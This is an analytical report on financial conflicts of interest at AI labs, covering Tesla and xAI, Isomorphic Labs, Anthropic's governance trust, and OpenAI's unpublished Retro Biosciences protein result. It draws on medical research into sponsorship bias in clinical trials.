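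The choice of court could determine whether anyone examines the complaint. A Delaware court held a full trial when Tesla shareholders sued over the company's purchase of SolarCity, a solar business that Musk chaired, although Musk won. Texas now lets companies restrict derivative suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026). David had a fair point that Tesla's shareholders voted for this arrangement, but some probably wanted the move for other reasons, and those who voted against it are bound by it too.

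### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs spun out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to commercialize AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). Hassabis is its founder and chief executive. In May 2026, the company raised $2.1 billion in its second round of outside funding. The venture firm Thrive Capital led the round (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The other investors were Alphabet, its investment arms GV and CapitalG, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, Singapore's Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund.

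An executive who runs two companies for the same parent may gain mainly through pay, reputation and any shares in the parent, unlike Altman with Retro. This is still a conflict of interest, as is Altman's board seat at Merge Labs. But the executive has no shares in the venture itself, so a disclosure rule based on dollar amounts might not show how strong the conflict is.

Common ownership reduces the conflict over price. If Alphabet owned all of Isomorphic, DeepMind could give it $100 million of free work without making Alphabet's shareholders poorer. But if outsiders owned 20% of Isomorphic, Alphabet's shareholders would in effect give them $20 million. If DeepMind charged too much, the outside investors would lose instead. Thrive and Temasek are experienced investors and could have negotiated such terms before they invested, much as a board can protect a company that deals with its own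 director.

Common ownership does much less to support claims about what the models can do. BioSpace noted that Isomorphic had not disclosed a drug molecule or begun a clinical trial when it raised the money. Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told BioSpace that AI drug companies had come under pressure over the previous two years to replace promises about their technology with clinical results. BioSpace linked Isomorphic's escape from this pressure to Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo", the benefit of the lab's scientific reputation.

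In the funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs quoted Hassabis calling the round "a massive vote of confidence" and its president, Max Jaderberg, saying that its drug design engine works. The investment is weak evidence that the engine works. Investors sometimes see confidential data, but a venture investor can reasonably back a company that will probably fail, provided the potential return is large enough, and Alphabet was investing in its own subsidiary.

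Hassabis's role running both DeepMind and Isomorphic also affects what DeepMind shares with other scientists. Publishing a model's code helps researchers check the model, but it also helps Isomorphic's competitors. This tension became public when DeepMind delayed releasing AlphaFold 3's code. Hassabis could not easily recuse himself from such decisions because they are central to both his jobs. Alphabet's management can overrule him, but it has little financial reason to correct a claim that makes two of its businesses look better.

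One of the new investors in Isomorphic, a British government fund, also complicates outside testing, because the government runs the AI Security Institute, which tests leading AI models. The fund's stake is probably too small and remote to influence the institute's staff, but it gives the government a slight financial interest in DeepMind's reputation.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to give some power over the company to people who don't own any of it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The trust was originally meant to elect one of five directors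 at first and three eventually (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares, which were worth about $21.3 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on November 20, the day the offering closed. A 10% rise in the share price would bring each founder $2.1 billion, or about $430 million after they give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged. Even the smaller figure is more than 16 times what Altman would gain from a 10% rise in Retro. Because these are shares in the lab itself, they give the founders a reason to exaggerate what a model can do or to release it early, but no reason to favour a particular customer.

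Trustees without shares don't have that incentive, though they can have others. One trustee, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity, and another, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Both organisations need donors. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $75 billion at the same closing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. If the fund began to support a trustee's organisation, that trustee could come to depend on Anthropic's success without owning a share. This is hypothetical, but the ban on shareholding would not prevent it. The ban also doesn't stop an Anthropic executive from investing in a customer, because it applies only to trustees.

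The trust's directors can also have ties to customers. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, as one of them in October 2026. If Novartis bought extensive access to Anthropic's models, he would be running the buyer while helping to oversee the seller. Item 404's exception for people whose only link is a board seat would not apply, because he is an executive at Novartis. Recusal would be fairly easy, since the board has six other seats and he does not manage Anthropic's staff.

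The trust's power against determined founders is debatable. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which lets them choose the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. According to loops, before the listing one of the trust's four board seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tied vote. The trustees also rely heavily on the company for information about its models, and METR, an outside evaluator, has criticised Anthropic's published evidence on the models' risks.

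The founders' pledge reduces what they stand to gain but leaves their authority almost intact. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two further agreements that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to charities. The pledge lessens conflicts of interest because the same people make the decisions with less of their own money at stake, but it doesn't address concerns that they make those decisions badly.

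### Anthropic's suppliers and investors

Anthropic's largest disclosed dealings with its owners are with companies that supply its computing power. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind. Broadcom provides computing equipment, has promised up to $42 billion of credit to cover the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares in November.

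Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no general voting rights. Item 404 counts an outside shareholder as a related person only if it owns more than 5% of a class of voting stock, so the rule may not cover Anthropic's deals with either company, even though each owns more than a tenth of it. Anthropic published its main financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom as exhibits to its filing, but Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the price of the chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and several conversion prices. SEC rules let a company redact details it considers confidential and not material. As a result, readers can't tell whether Anthropic is paying too much to a supplier that is also an owner.

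The hidden revenue targets could also affect safety judgments. If a lab must reach a sales target before an investor releases more money, a delay for testing could cost it far more than the lost sales. Nobody can recuse themselves from this incentive, because it applies to the whole company. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

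### Who gains, who pays and who can object

| Form of ownership | Who gains from a generous deal or a flattering claim | Who bears the cost | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's leader owns part of another company (Altman and Retro) | The leader and the other company's investors | The lab's owners if it overpays; people who rely on the claim | The lab's board, and shareholders once it lists |
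| One person runs the lab's parent and a customer (Musk) | Musk, if the deal favours the company in which he owns the larger share | The other company's shareholders; people who use Grok | The two boards; Tesla's shareholders, probably in Texas |
| One parent owns the lab and its sister company (Hassabis) | Alphabet and Isomorphic's outside investors | Whichever set of investors loses on price; scientists who cannot check a result | Alphabet's management; outside investors, through their contracts |
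| Some overseers may not hold the lab's shares (Anthropic) | Founders, employees and suppliers that own shares | Public shareholders if Anthropic overpays a supplier; users and the public if it releases a model too early | The trust, through the directors it elects |

Most of the people who could object are investors or represent them. They have good reason to challenge a bad price, because it costs them money, but less reason to challenge a flattering claim, because it usually makes their shares more valuable. Anthropic's trustees are the exception, since they have formal power and no direct holding. But their power is mainly to choose directors, which is a slow way to stop a misleading announcement or a hasty release.

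The conflicts also differ in how easy they would be to end. Altman could sell his shares in Retro or give control of them to someone who would. Alphabet could appoint a different chief executive at Isomorphic, but Isomorphic would lose much of Hassabis's attention and expertise. Musk would have to give up control of either SpaceX or Tesla, and shareholders in both companies have invested partly because he runs them.

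## A published result: OpenAI's protein model and Retro Biosciences

*Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how an OpenAI model redesigned two proteins for Retro Biosciences, the anti-ageing drug company in which Altman owns shares. The new proteins seemed to turn ordinary human cells into stem cells much more effectively than the natural ones. The claim made OpenAI's model look capable and gave Retro good publicity, so Altman stood to gain if people believed it. OpenAI also gave enough detail for outsiders to see which parts of the claim are well supported.

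### Altman's investment in Retro

Altman invested in Retro privately in 2021. When the company launched in April 2022, it announced $180 million of funding but concealed his involvement because of concerns that his name could "prove a distraction", according to Gizmodo. In March 2023, MIT Technology Review's *The Download* revealed that he had provided the entire sum. Fortune (2023) quoted him saying he had put "all my liquid net worth" into two companies, Retro and Helion. At the end of 2025, his Retro stake was worth $78 million more than his original investment, although he may have added money in between.

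MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has created an AI model for longevity science* (2025) first reported the protein work on January 17, 2025. Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-Lacroix, did not answer the magazine's questions about whether the company was raising money. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that Retro was raising $1 billion, some of it from Altman. The news of the protein work reached potential investors when it was most useful to Retro, though there is no evidence that anyone timed it to help the fundraising. Altman's interest in the share price was slightly mixed, since a higher valuation would have raised both the value of his existing shares and the price of his new ones.

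In May 2026, Retro Biosciences' *Next Phase* (2026) announced the initial close of a round that valued the company at $1.8 billion before the new money. Retro listed AI-enabled protein engineering among its programmes, so the OpenAI work may have helped a little. But its most advanced product is a pill unrelated to the redesigned proteins.

### How the model and the experiments worked

The Yamanaka factors are four proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Shinya Yamanaka discovered their effect in 2006 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2012. The resulting cells are pluripotent, meaning they can develop into any tissue in the body, and companies hope to use them to grow replacement cells for patients. A milder use of the factors may also make old cells behave like younger ones without turning them into stem cells. Converting adult cells to stem cells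 is very inefficient. OpenAI says that typically less than 0.1% of cells convert, and that conversion takes three weeks or more.

Better proteins might help, but there are far too many candidates to test. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. SOX2 has 317 of them and KLF4 has 513, so the number of possible pairs of the same lengths is

20^(317 + 513) ≈ 10^1,080.

Biologists usually change a few amino acids at a time and keep whatever works, which explores only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

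OpenAI built its protein model, GPT-4b micro, from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, one of the general models behind ChatGPT. It trained the model further, mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and data on three-dimensional structures. Many training examples included a written description of the protein, related proteins from other species, or proteins that interact with it, so the model could take similar information in a prompt and produce a new sequence to match. According to MIT Technology Review, Retro's scientists gave the model a series of examples before asking for a new design.

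OpenAI argued that this approach suited SOX2 and KLF4 because most of each protein has no fixed shape for a model like AlphaFold to predict.

Retro tested the designs in human fibroblasts, cells from skin and connective tissue. Its scientists gave the cells a set of Yamanaka factors that included a redesigned protein, then looked for markers, which are molecules that cells make as they become more like stem cells. SSEA-4 appears early, while TRA-1-60 and NANOG appear later. Over 30% of the SOX2 designs did better than natural SOX2 on key markers, even though they differed from it by more than 100 amino acids on average, about a third of the protein. Random changes on that scale would almost certainly have stopped the protein from working.

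The team then redesigned KLF4, and 14 of the new versions beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 tests. OpenAI calls this a hit rate of nearly 50%, which implies that Retro tested about 30 versions. Retro then combined the best versions of both proteins. In three independent experiments, the combinations increased early and late markers, and the late ones appeared several days sooner than with the natural factors. OpenAI summarised the improvement as a more than 50-fold increase in marker expression.

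### From markers to stem cells and patients

The claim became more precise between January and August. In January, MIT Technology Review, citing an OpenAI blog post, reported that the new proteins were more than 50 times "as effective", at least on some preliminary measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* made the weaker claim of "up to 50 times". OpenAI's August wording is better because it refers to the expression of markers, and a cell can make a marker without ever becoming a stem cell. *Induced pluripotent stem cell reprogramming* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum in which cells pass through intermediate states and only a few become pluripotent. A 50-fold rise in a marker could therefore accompany a much smaller rise in the number of cells that become pluripotent.

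Retro also delivered the new factors as mRNA, a temporary set of genetic instructions, to a different type of cell from three donors over 50. Within seven days, more than 30% of the cells had begun to make SSEA-4 and TRA-1-60. OpenAI adds that over 85% of "these cells" switched on their own copies of important stem-cell genes, but it is unclear which cells it means. If it means 85% of the 30%, about a quarter of the original cells switched on those genes. If it means cells from colonies that already looked like stem cells, the share of the original cells could be far lower.

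The resulting stem cells could also develop into all three of an embryo's basic tissue layers, and their chromosomes looked normal. These are much better tests of successful reprogramming than a marker is. The results suggest that the new factors can make real stem cells, but OpenAI published no side-by-side count of finished cell lines to show how much more often the new factors succeed than the natural ones. It wrote that the results "consistently surpassed benchmarks" from lines that contract laboratories had made with the standard factors, but gave no numbers.

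Any benefit to patients is much further away. Retro's pill, RTR242, is in an early clinical trial and is meant to restart autophagy, the process cells use to break down and recycle damaged parts. For its cell therapies, Retro plans to reprogram cells outside the body, turn them into the type a patient needs and transplant them. Better reprogramming factors might make those cells quicker or cheaper to produce, but patients would benefit only if the transplants worked.

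Betts-Lacroix was fairly careful in describing the result in *Cellular Reprogramming*, a set of interviews with biotech leaders published in 2026. He described higher marker expression in lab studies and called the proteins an addition to his scientists' tools. Human testing of cellular reprogramming has barely begun. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported in June that researchers had treated the first participant in a trial.

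### The 50-fold figure

A fold-change is one number divided by another, so it becomes very unstable when the second number is close to zero. Suppose a laboratory examines 10,000 cells with the natural factors and 10,000 with the new ones, and finds a marker on 100 of the cells with the new factors. The table shows how the fold-change depends on the number of cells with the natural factors that have the marker. All the numbers are invented.

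| Marked cells, natural factors | Marked cells, new factors | Fold-change | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 100 | Undefined | 1.00 |

A difference of a few cells, which could easily come from chance or a stray stain, moves the fold-change from 25 to 100 but barely changes the difference in percentage points. If the natural factors had produced 1,000 marked cells, a miscount of two or three would not have mattered.

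Some of Retro's baselines were this low. In its pilot tests, the standard factors produced no cells with TRA-1-60. In later experiments with the combined proteins, the scientists could not detect the late markers on day 10 in cells with the natural factors. Nobody can calculate a 50-fold increase from zero, so the figure must come from another marker, another experiment, or a minimum value substituted for zero, but OpenAI does not specify which.

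The day of measurement also matters. If the natural factors need three weeks to work, a test on day 10 is too early to show their full effect. The new proteins may mainly make reprogramming faster, so the gap could be enormous on day 10 and modest on day 21. Speed would still be valuable to a company growing cells for patients, but it is a different benefit from producing more stem cells in the end.

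The improvement looks real despite these problems. One group of cells showed late markers and the other showed none, which is a striking difference, especially if it recurred in three experiments. OpenAI could have conveyed it better by giving the percentage for each group, the day of measurement and the number of cells.

### Were the earlier methods a fair comparison?

OpenAI contrasts its hit rates with those of traditional screens, which it says are typically below 10%, and with an earlier attempt to improve KLF4 in which one design out of 19 worked. The model probably did better than these methods, but it is hard to judge by how much. The earlier KLF4 researchers changed a single amino acid at a time, and separate teams can use different cells, measure different markers and define success differently. One success in 19 is about 5%, but with so few attempts the underlying rate could plausibly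 be as high as 26%.

OpenAI counted a design as a hit if it produced markers at a higher rate than the baseline, and did not give a minimum margin. Random variation would put a design that works exactly as well as the natural protein above the baseline about half the time, so a lab with no minimum margin could record a hit where there was no improvement. A lab that required the marker rate to double would report fewer hits from the same data. This is less of a concern for the KLF4 designs, because they had to beat the best SOX2 mixtures, which were already better than the natural factors.

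Retro could have made a fairer comparison with the SOX2 variants that its scientists designed by hand and tested in the same type of cells during the pilot. John Hallman, an OpenAI researcher, told MIT Technology Review that the model's proteins seemed better "across the board" than those the scientists had produced themselves. But OpenAI's text gives no hit rate for the hand-made designs, so readers cannot tell how much better the model's proteins were.

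Biologists had also made very effective factors by other means, such as attaching an extra segment that helps the protein switch genes on. Chen and colleagues cite one such set that increased reprogramming efficiency about 100-fold. The 2015 review *Reprogramming barriers and enhancers* describes SOX proteins with a single changed amino acid that worked five to seven times as well as SOX2 in mouse cells. *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species* reports that researchers have more recently built "super-SOX" proteins that greatly increase efficiency in human cells.

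These numbers come from different cells and measurements, so they can't show which protein works best. But they limit what OpenAI's comparison can show. GPT-4b micro seems to have beaten the method of making a few small mutations, a real achievement, but may not have beaten the best proteins that people had already made. Testing Retro's proteins and super-SOX in the same experiment would help settle this. Similarly, a new drug can look good in a trial that compares it with a weak competitor.

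### The DNA-damage test

Retro also tested whether the new factors could help rejuvenate cells. Its scientists treated human fibroblasts with doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that breaks DNA. They then gave the cells the natural factors, one of two redesigned mixtures called RS4 and RS5, or a fluorescent protein as a control, and measured γ-H2AX, a marker of breaks through both strands of the DNA. A lower reading suggests that fewer breaks remain.

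| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Fluorescent control and RS4 | 0.03 |
| Fluorescent control and RS5 | 0.01 |
| Natural factors and RS4 | 0.04 |
| Natural factors and RS5 | Not reported |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments really had the same effect. Researchers often treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant, but the more comparisons they make, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. A simple and rather strict correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

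0.05 / 4 = 0.0125.

Only the difference between RS5 and the fluorescent control passes this test. The comparison with the natural factors matters more, because OpenAI concluded that the new mixture reduces DNA damage more effectively than those factors do. Its evidence is one p-value of 0.04, with no result given for RS5. A group could also have a lower reading because more of its badly damaged cells died, which would make the survivors look healthier even if no cell had repaired its DNA any better.

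This is suggestive evidence from an early experiment, and it is much weaker than the evidence that the new proteins increase stem-cell markers. A follow-up with one main comparison chosen in advance could strengthen it considerably.

### Who did the work, and who could check it

OpenAI credits only contributors from OpenAI and Retro. Hallman and Aaron Jaech of OpenAI led the model's development with Rico Meinl of Retro, and Retro's scientists ran the laboratory tests. OpenAI lists Boris Power, who leads its research partnerships, and Betts-Lacroix under "leadership". It published the results on its own website and names no outside laboratory that repeated the experiments or independent statistician who analysed the data. Nearly everyone who worked on the project would have had some reason to hope that it succeeded, even if Altman had never heard of it.

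The outside expert in the January article also had a connection to Retro. Vadim Gladyshev, who studies ageing at Harvard, consults with the company, as MIT Technology Review disclosed. He told the magazine that better ways of making stem cells would be "extremely useful", which was a comment on the need for such a method, not on the result.

In January 2025 the companies planned to publish their results, which outside scientists could not judge until they did. The August 2025 announcement still seems to be the fullest account. As of December 2026, no preprint, public dataset or peer-reviewed paper on the redesigned proteins appears to have followed, and no outside laboratory appears to have reported a replication. OpenAI describes replication across several donors, cell types and delivery methods, which makes a fluke less likely, but the companies did this work themselves. In an August 2026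 review, Chen and colleagues discuss several other engineered factors but do not mention Retro's.

There is also no published evidence that the result is wrong. Few laboratories may have tried to check it, and the main obstacle is probably a lack of information. With the amino-acid sequences, another lab could order the genes and repeat the experiment without GPT-4b micro. OpenAI did not publish the sequences, even though it said it wanted the findings to be "discoverable and replicable". Retro may have wanted to protect its commercial rights first. Checking the model's hit rate would be harder, because that would require either the model or a full list of the designs, including the failures.

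OpenAI has shared more about some of its later work in biology. It released full papers with *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), on a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026). It has also widened access to its models. GPT-4b micro was never broadly available, but OpenAI offers a newer life-sciences model to eligible organisations around the world (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026).

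The order of events suggests that OpenAI may simply have learned to publish more after the Retro project, its first with a model focused on biological data. But Ginkgo is not on the court's list of Altman's investments, so the difference in publication could also mean that OpenAI set a lower standard for Retro, which he partly owned. A paper on the Retro proteins, even now, would do a lot to remove that suspicion.

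### The note about Altman

The August announcement includes this disclosure: "Sam Altman is an investor in Retro Biosciences. OpenAI's research team formed the collaboration." It gives readers the most important fact and is a clear improvement on 2022, when Retro concealed his involvement. But "investor" could describe someone with $10,000 in the company or someone with $258 million. OpenAI did not mention that Altman had provided all of Retro's launch funding, or that he had been due to invest more that year. The disclosure also comes in the last lines, after the results and credits, where many readers will never see it.

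The second sentence seems intended to reassure readers that Altman did not arrange the project. MIT Technology Review gave a different account of how it began, reporting that Retro had approached OpenAI about a year earlier and that the connection "did not happen by chance", given Altman's investment. OpenAI told the magazine that Altman was not directly involved in the project and that his other investments never influence its decisions.

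Both accounts could be true. Retro may have approached OpenAI, and OpenAI's researchers may have agreed without consulting Altman. But his stake had been public since March 2023, well before the project started, so the researchers probably knew that their chief executive had put a large part of his fortune into Retro. It would be more informative to know whether other longevity companies had asked for a custom model, and what OpenAI told them. The note also leaves out whether OpenAI's board reviewed the project, who approved the announcement, and who owns the redesigned proteins.

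OpenAI also said no money had changed hands. This rules out an inflated payment to Retro, but it means Retro got a custom model and OpenAI engineers' time without paying cash. OpenAI received laboratory results and publicity in return, which may well have been a fair exchange. Without a price, though, a director would have found it harder to judge whether OpenAI was too generous.

### AlphaFold 3

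Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs, had a related conflict over AlphaFold 3. The model predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs. The two companies published it in Nature in May 2024, with Hassabis among the authors, but did not release the code. Isomorphic could use the model to design drugs, while other scientists could use it only through a website that limited the number of predictions and banned commercial use.

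Many scientists objected, and some organised an open letter to the journal. They argued that readers could not properly test a model they could not run, and that Nature normally expects authors to share their code. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code and let academic researchers apply for the model's weights, the learned numbers it needs to run. It still did not allow commercial use.

AlphaFold 3 was still much easier to check than the Retro result, even before DeepMind released its code. It had a peer-reviewed paper that described the method in detail, and scientists could use the website to compare some of its predictions with structures they had already worked out in the laboratory. But DeepMind's restrictions helped its sister company, Isomorphic, more directly, because they kept a useful tool from competitors.

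The November release also shows that a lab can let outsiders test a claim without giving competitors the product. OpenAI and Retro could do something similar by sending the protein sequences to academic laboratories under an agreement barring commercial use. Biotechnology companies often share materials on such terms. A laboratory experienced with stem cells could repeat the main experiment within a few weeks.

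## Comparisons of sponsored and independent medical studies

OpenAI might have described its protein result the same way if Altman had owned no shares in Retro. One announcement can't show whether his stake made a difference, because nobody can see what a disinterested team would have written. Medical researchers partly get around this problem by comparing many studies. To look for funding bias, the tendency of studies to favour the product of whoever pays for them, they separate the studies that the product's maker paid for from the rest and count how often each group favours the product.

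### The Cochrane review

The main summary of these comparisons is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

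The review reports its results as risk ratios. Each risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
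| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

To turn 1.27 into a number of trials, one has to assume how often independent trials succeed. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, looked at trials in three leading medical journals and found that 93 of the 244 with non-profit funding, or 38%, had favoured the treatment. With that as the baseline,

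0.38 × 1.27 = 0.48,

so about 48 of every 100 sponsored trials would favour the product instead of 38. The confidence interval puts the number between 44 and 52. On these figures, about one in five of the sponsors' favourable results is a surplus over what independent researchers would have reported, but a reader has no way of telling which ones.

Poor technique does not seem to be the reason. Reviewers usually assess a trial by checking whether the researchers allocated patients to treatments at random, whether the doctors enrolling patients could guess the next allocation, whether patients and assessors were kept unaware of who was getting which treatment (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported all the outcomes they had measured. Sponsored studies did better than other studies on blinding and about equally well on the other four.

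These checks mostly assess whether a trial was a fair test of the question it was designed to address. A trial can pass all of them even if the sponsor compared its drug with a weak competitor, and nobody can apply them to a trial that was never published. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship produces a bias that the standard checks cannot explain.

The finding on harms is the least certain of the five, although it is the closest to an AI lab's safety judgments. The interval of 0.64 to 2.93 means that sponsored studies might report reassuring results about a third less often than other studies, or nearly three times as often. The review therefore does not show that sponsors play down side effects, but there is some evidence of a different kind. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) mention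 their group's earlier work on older antidepressants, which found that journal articles' accounts of serious side effects were often incomplete and did not match US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records.

The review is also ageing. Its authors stopped searching in 2015, so it covers few trials from the period in which registration became routine.

### Researchers with a personal stake

Most of the Cochrane evidence is about who paid for a study, but Altman's interest in the Retro experiments was personal. The closest medical comparison is a trial whose investigators have their own financial ties to the drug's manufacturer.

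Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, randomly sampled 195 drug trials published in 2013. They treated the first and last authors as the principal investigators and looked for consulting fees, speaking fees, jobs, shares, patents and paid travel. Besides the published disclosures, they searched the investigators' other papers, Google, patent records and a database of company payments to doctors. They found 34 more investigators with ties, all of whom had had the opportunity to declare them in the trial paper but had not.

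| Principal investigators | Positive trials | Negative trials | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one with a financial tie | 103 | 29 | 78% |
| None with a financial tie | 33 | 30 | 52% |

Ahn and colleagues reported the difference as an odds ratio of 3.23. The odds of a positive result were 103 to 29 (3.55) in trials with a financial tie and 33 to 30 (1.10) in trials without one. When they adjusted for whether a company had funded the trial, the odds ratio was 3.57, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 7.7. Adjusting for the trial's size, design, speciality and several other features made little difference.

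In the unadjusted counts, conflicted investigators got positive results about one and a half times as often as other investigators (78% against 52%). The odds ratio of 3.57 is much larger because odds ratios exaggerate differences in frequency when the outcome is common. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), an older review, has the same problem with its odds ratio of 4.05 for company sponsorship. With a baseline of 38%, that ratio would mean 71 favourable trials in 100. This is still far more than the 48 implied by the Cochrane figure, so the use of an odds ratio explains only part of the gap between the two reviews.

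Ahn's data can't show that the ties caused the results. Companies may hire researchers who already believe in a drug, or whose earlier trials of it went well. The search for ties covered the two years before publication, and a trial often takes longer than that, so a company might have seen encouraging results before it paid some of the fees. Ties were also more common in company-funded trials, 84% of which had a conflicted investigator, compared with 31% of other trials. Among trials without company funding, the odds ratio was 2.53 with an interval of 0.42 to 15, which is too wide to show whether ties and results were associated.

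Ahn and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which 15.5% of 3,247 scientists said they had changed a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funding source. Ahn and colleagues suggest a return to having independent statisticians analyse major trials, a safeguard that medicine has largely dropped in favour of disclosure.

Only 41 of the 397 investigators in Ahn's sample owned shares, and the analysis did not separate them from people who had received a speaking fee. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado analysed share ownership separately. Of their 509 trials, 81 had at least one author who owned stock in the company funding the work, and 61 of those (75%) had a favourable outcome, compared with 40% of the other 428. After adjustment for funding and other kinds of tie, the odds ratio for a favourable outcome with stock ownership was 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86). No other tie, including a job at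 the company, still had a clear association with the outcome.

The paper gives a plausible reason, which is that a consultant usually gets the same fee however the trial turns out, but a shareholder may gain from a good result. Altman's position is like the shareholder's. Still, 74 of the 81 trials with shareholding authors had only company funding, and none had only non-profit funding, so the statistical model had little data for separating the effect of shares from that of sponsorship. The paper advises caution on this point. Shares may also be more common at companies testing a promising new drug, where employees often receive them as part of their pay.

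*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand-surgery trials, found no relationship between authors' conflicts and results that favoured the funder. A review of that many trials in one speciality could easily miss a moderate effect, or hand surgery may differ from other fields. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for people writing trial protocols, still relies on Ahn's result to explain why they should declare their interests.

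### The same drugs with different sponsors

Companies might sponsor better drugs, in which case sponsored trials would succeed more often even if every researcher behaved perfectly. A late-stage trial costs about $35 million on average, so a company has good reason to drop a weak drug before running one.

Tamar Oostrom tested this objection by comparing trials of the same drugs. In the 1990s and 2000s, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three other trials of the two drugs, Wyeth was not the sole funder, and Effexor did better in only one. Three trials are too few to prove anything, so *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) assembled 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

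The antidepressant paroxetine shows how the method works. In trials that its maker sponsored, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% on placebo. In the other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo. The difference that goes with sponsorship is therefore

(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points.

Subtracting the placebo results matters because some trials enrol patients who are likely to improve anyway. Oostrom then extended the comparison to all the drug pairs with a regression, which in simplified form is

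*efficacy = β × sponsored + usual efficacy of that drug in that pair + other factors.*

"Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not, and β is the extra efficacy associated with sponsorship, which was 0.17 standard deviations. The average drug in the sample beat the weakest arm of its trial by 0.35 standard deviations, so sponsorship made a drug look 49% more effective. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in the trial, compared with an average likelihood of 39%.

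Oostrom found that the objection was partly right. Companies do fund trials of more effective drugs, and they also test them against weaker competitors. But neither practice affects her main estimate, because it compares each drug's results only across trials that tested it against the same alternative. Timing could also explain the effect, if sponsored trials come early in a drug's life, just after a lucky run of results has won it approval. When she allowed for the time since approval, the effect fell only from 0.17 to 0.14.

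The effect was 83% of the average advantage when the trials being compared had different commercial sponsors, and 39% when the comparison included trials with no company sponsor. One would expect this difference if each of two rival companies biased the results in its own favour while an academic team had no preference.

Psychiatric drugs may be an extreme case, because a doctor scores the patient's mood or behaviour on a scale. Most of the data are on antidepressants, and Oostrom's estimate for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Trials can also differ in ways that aren't recorded in any published report, such as how closely the staff monitored patients.

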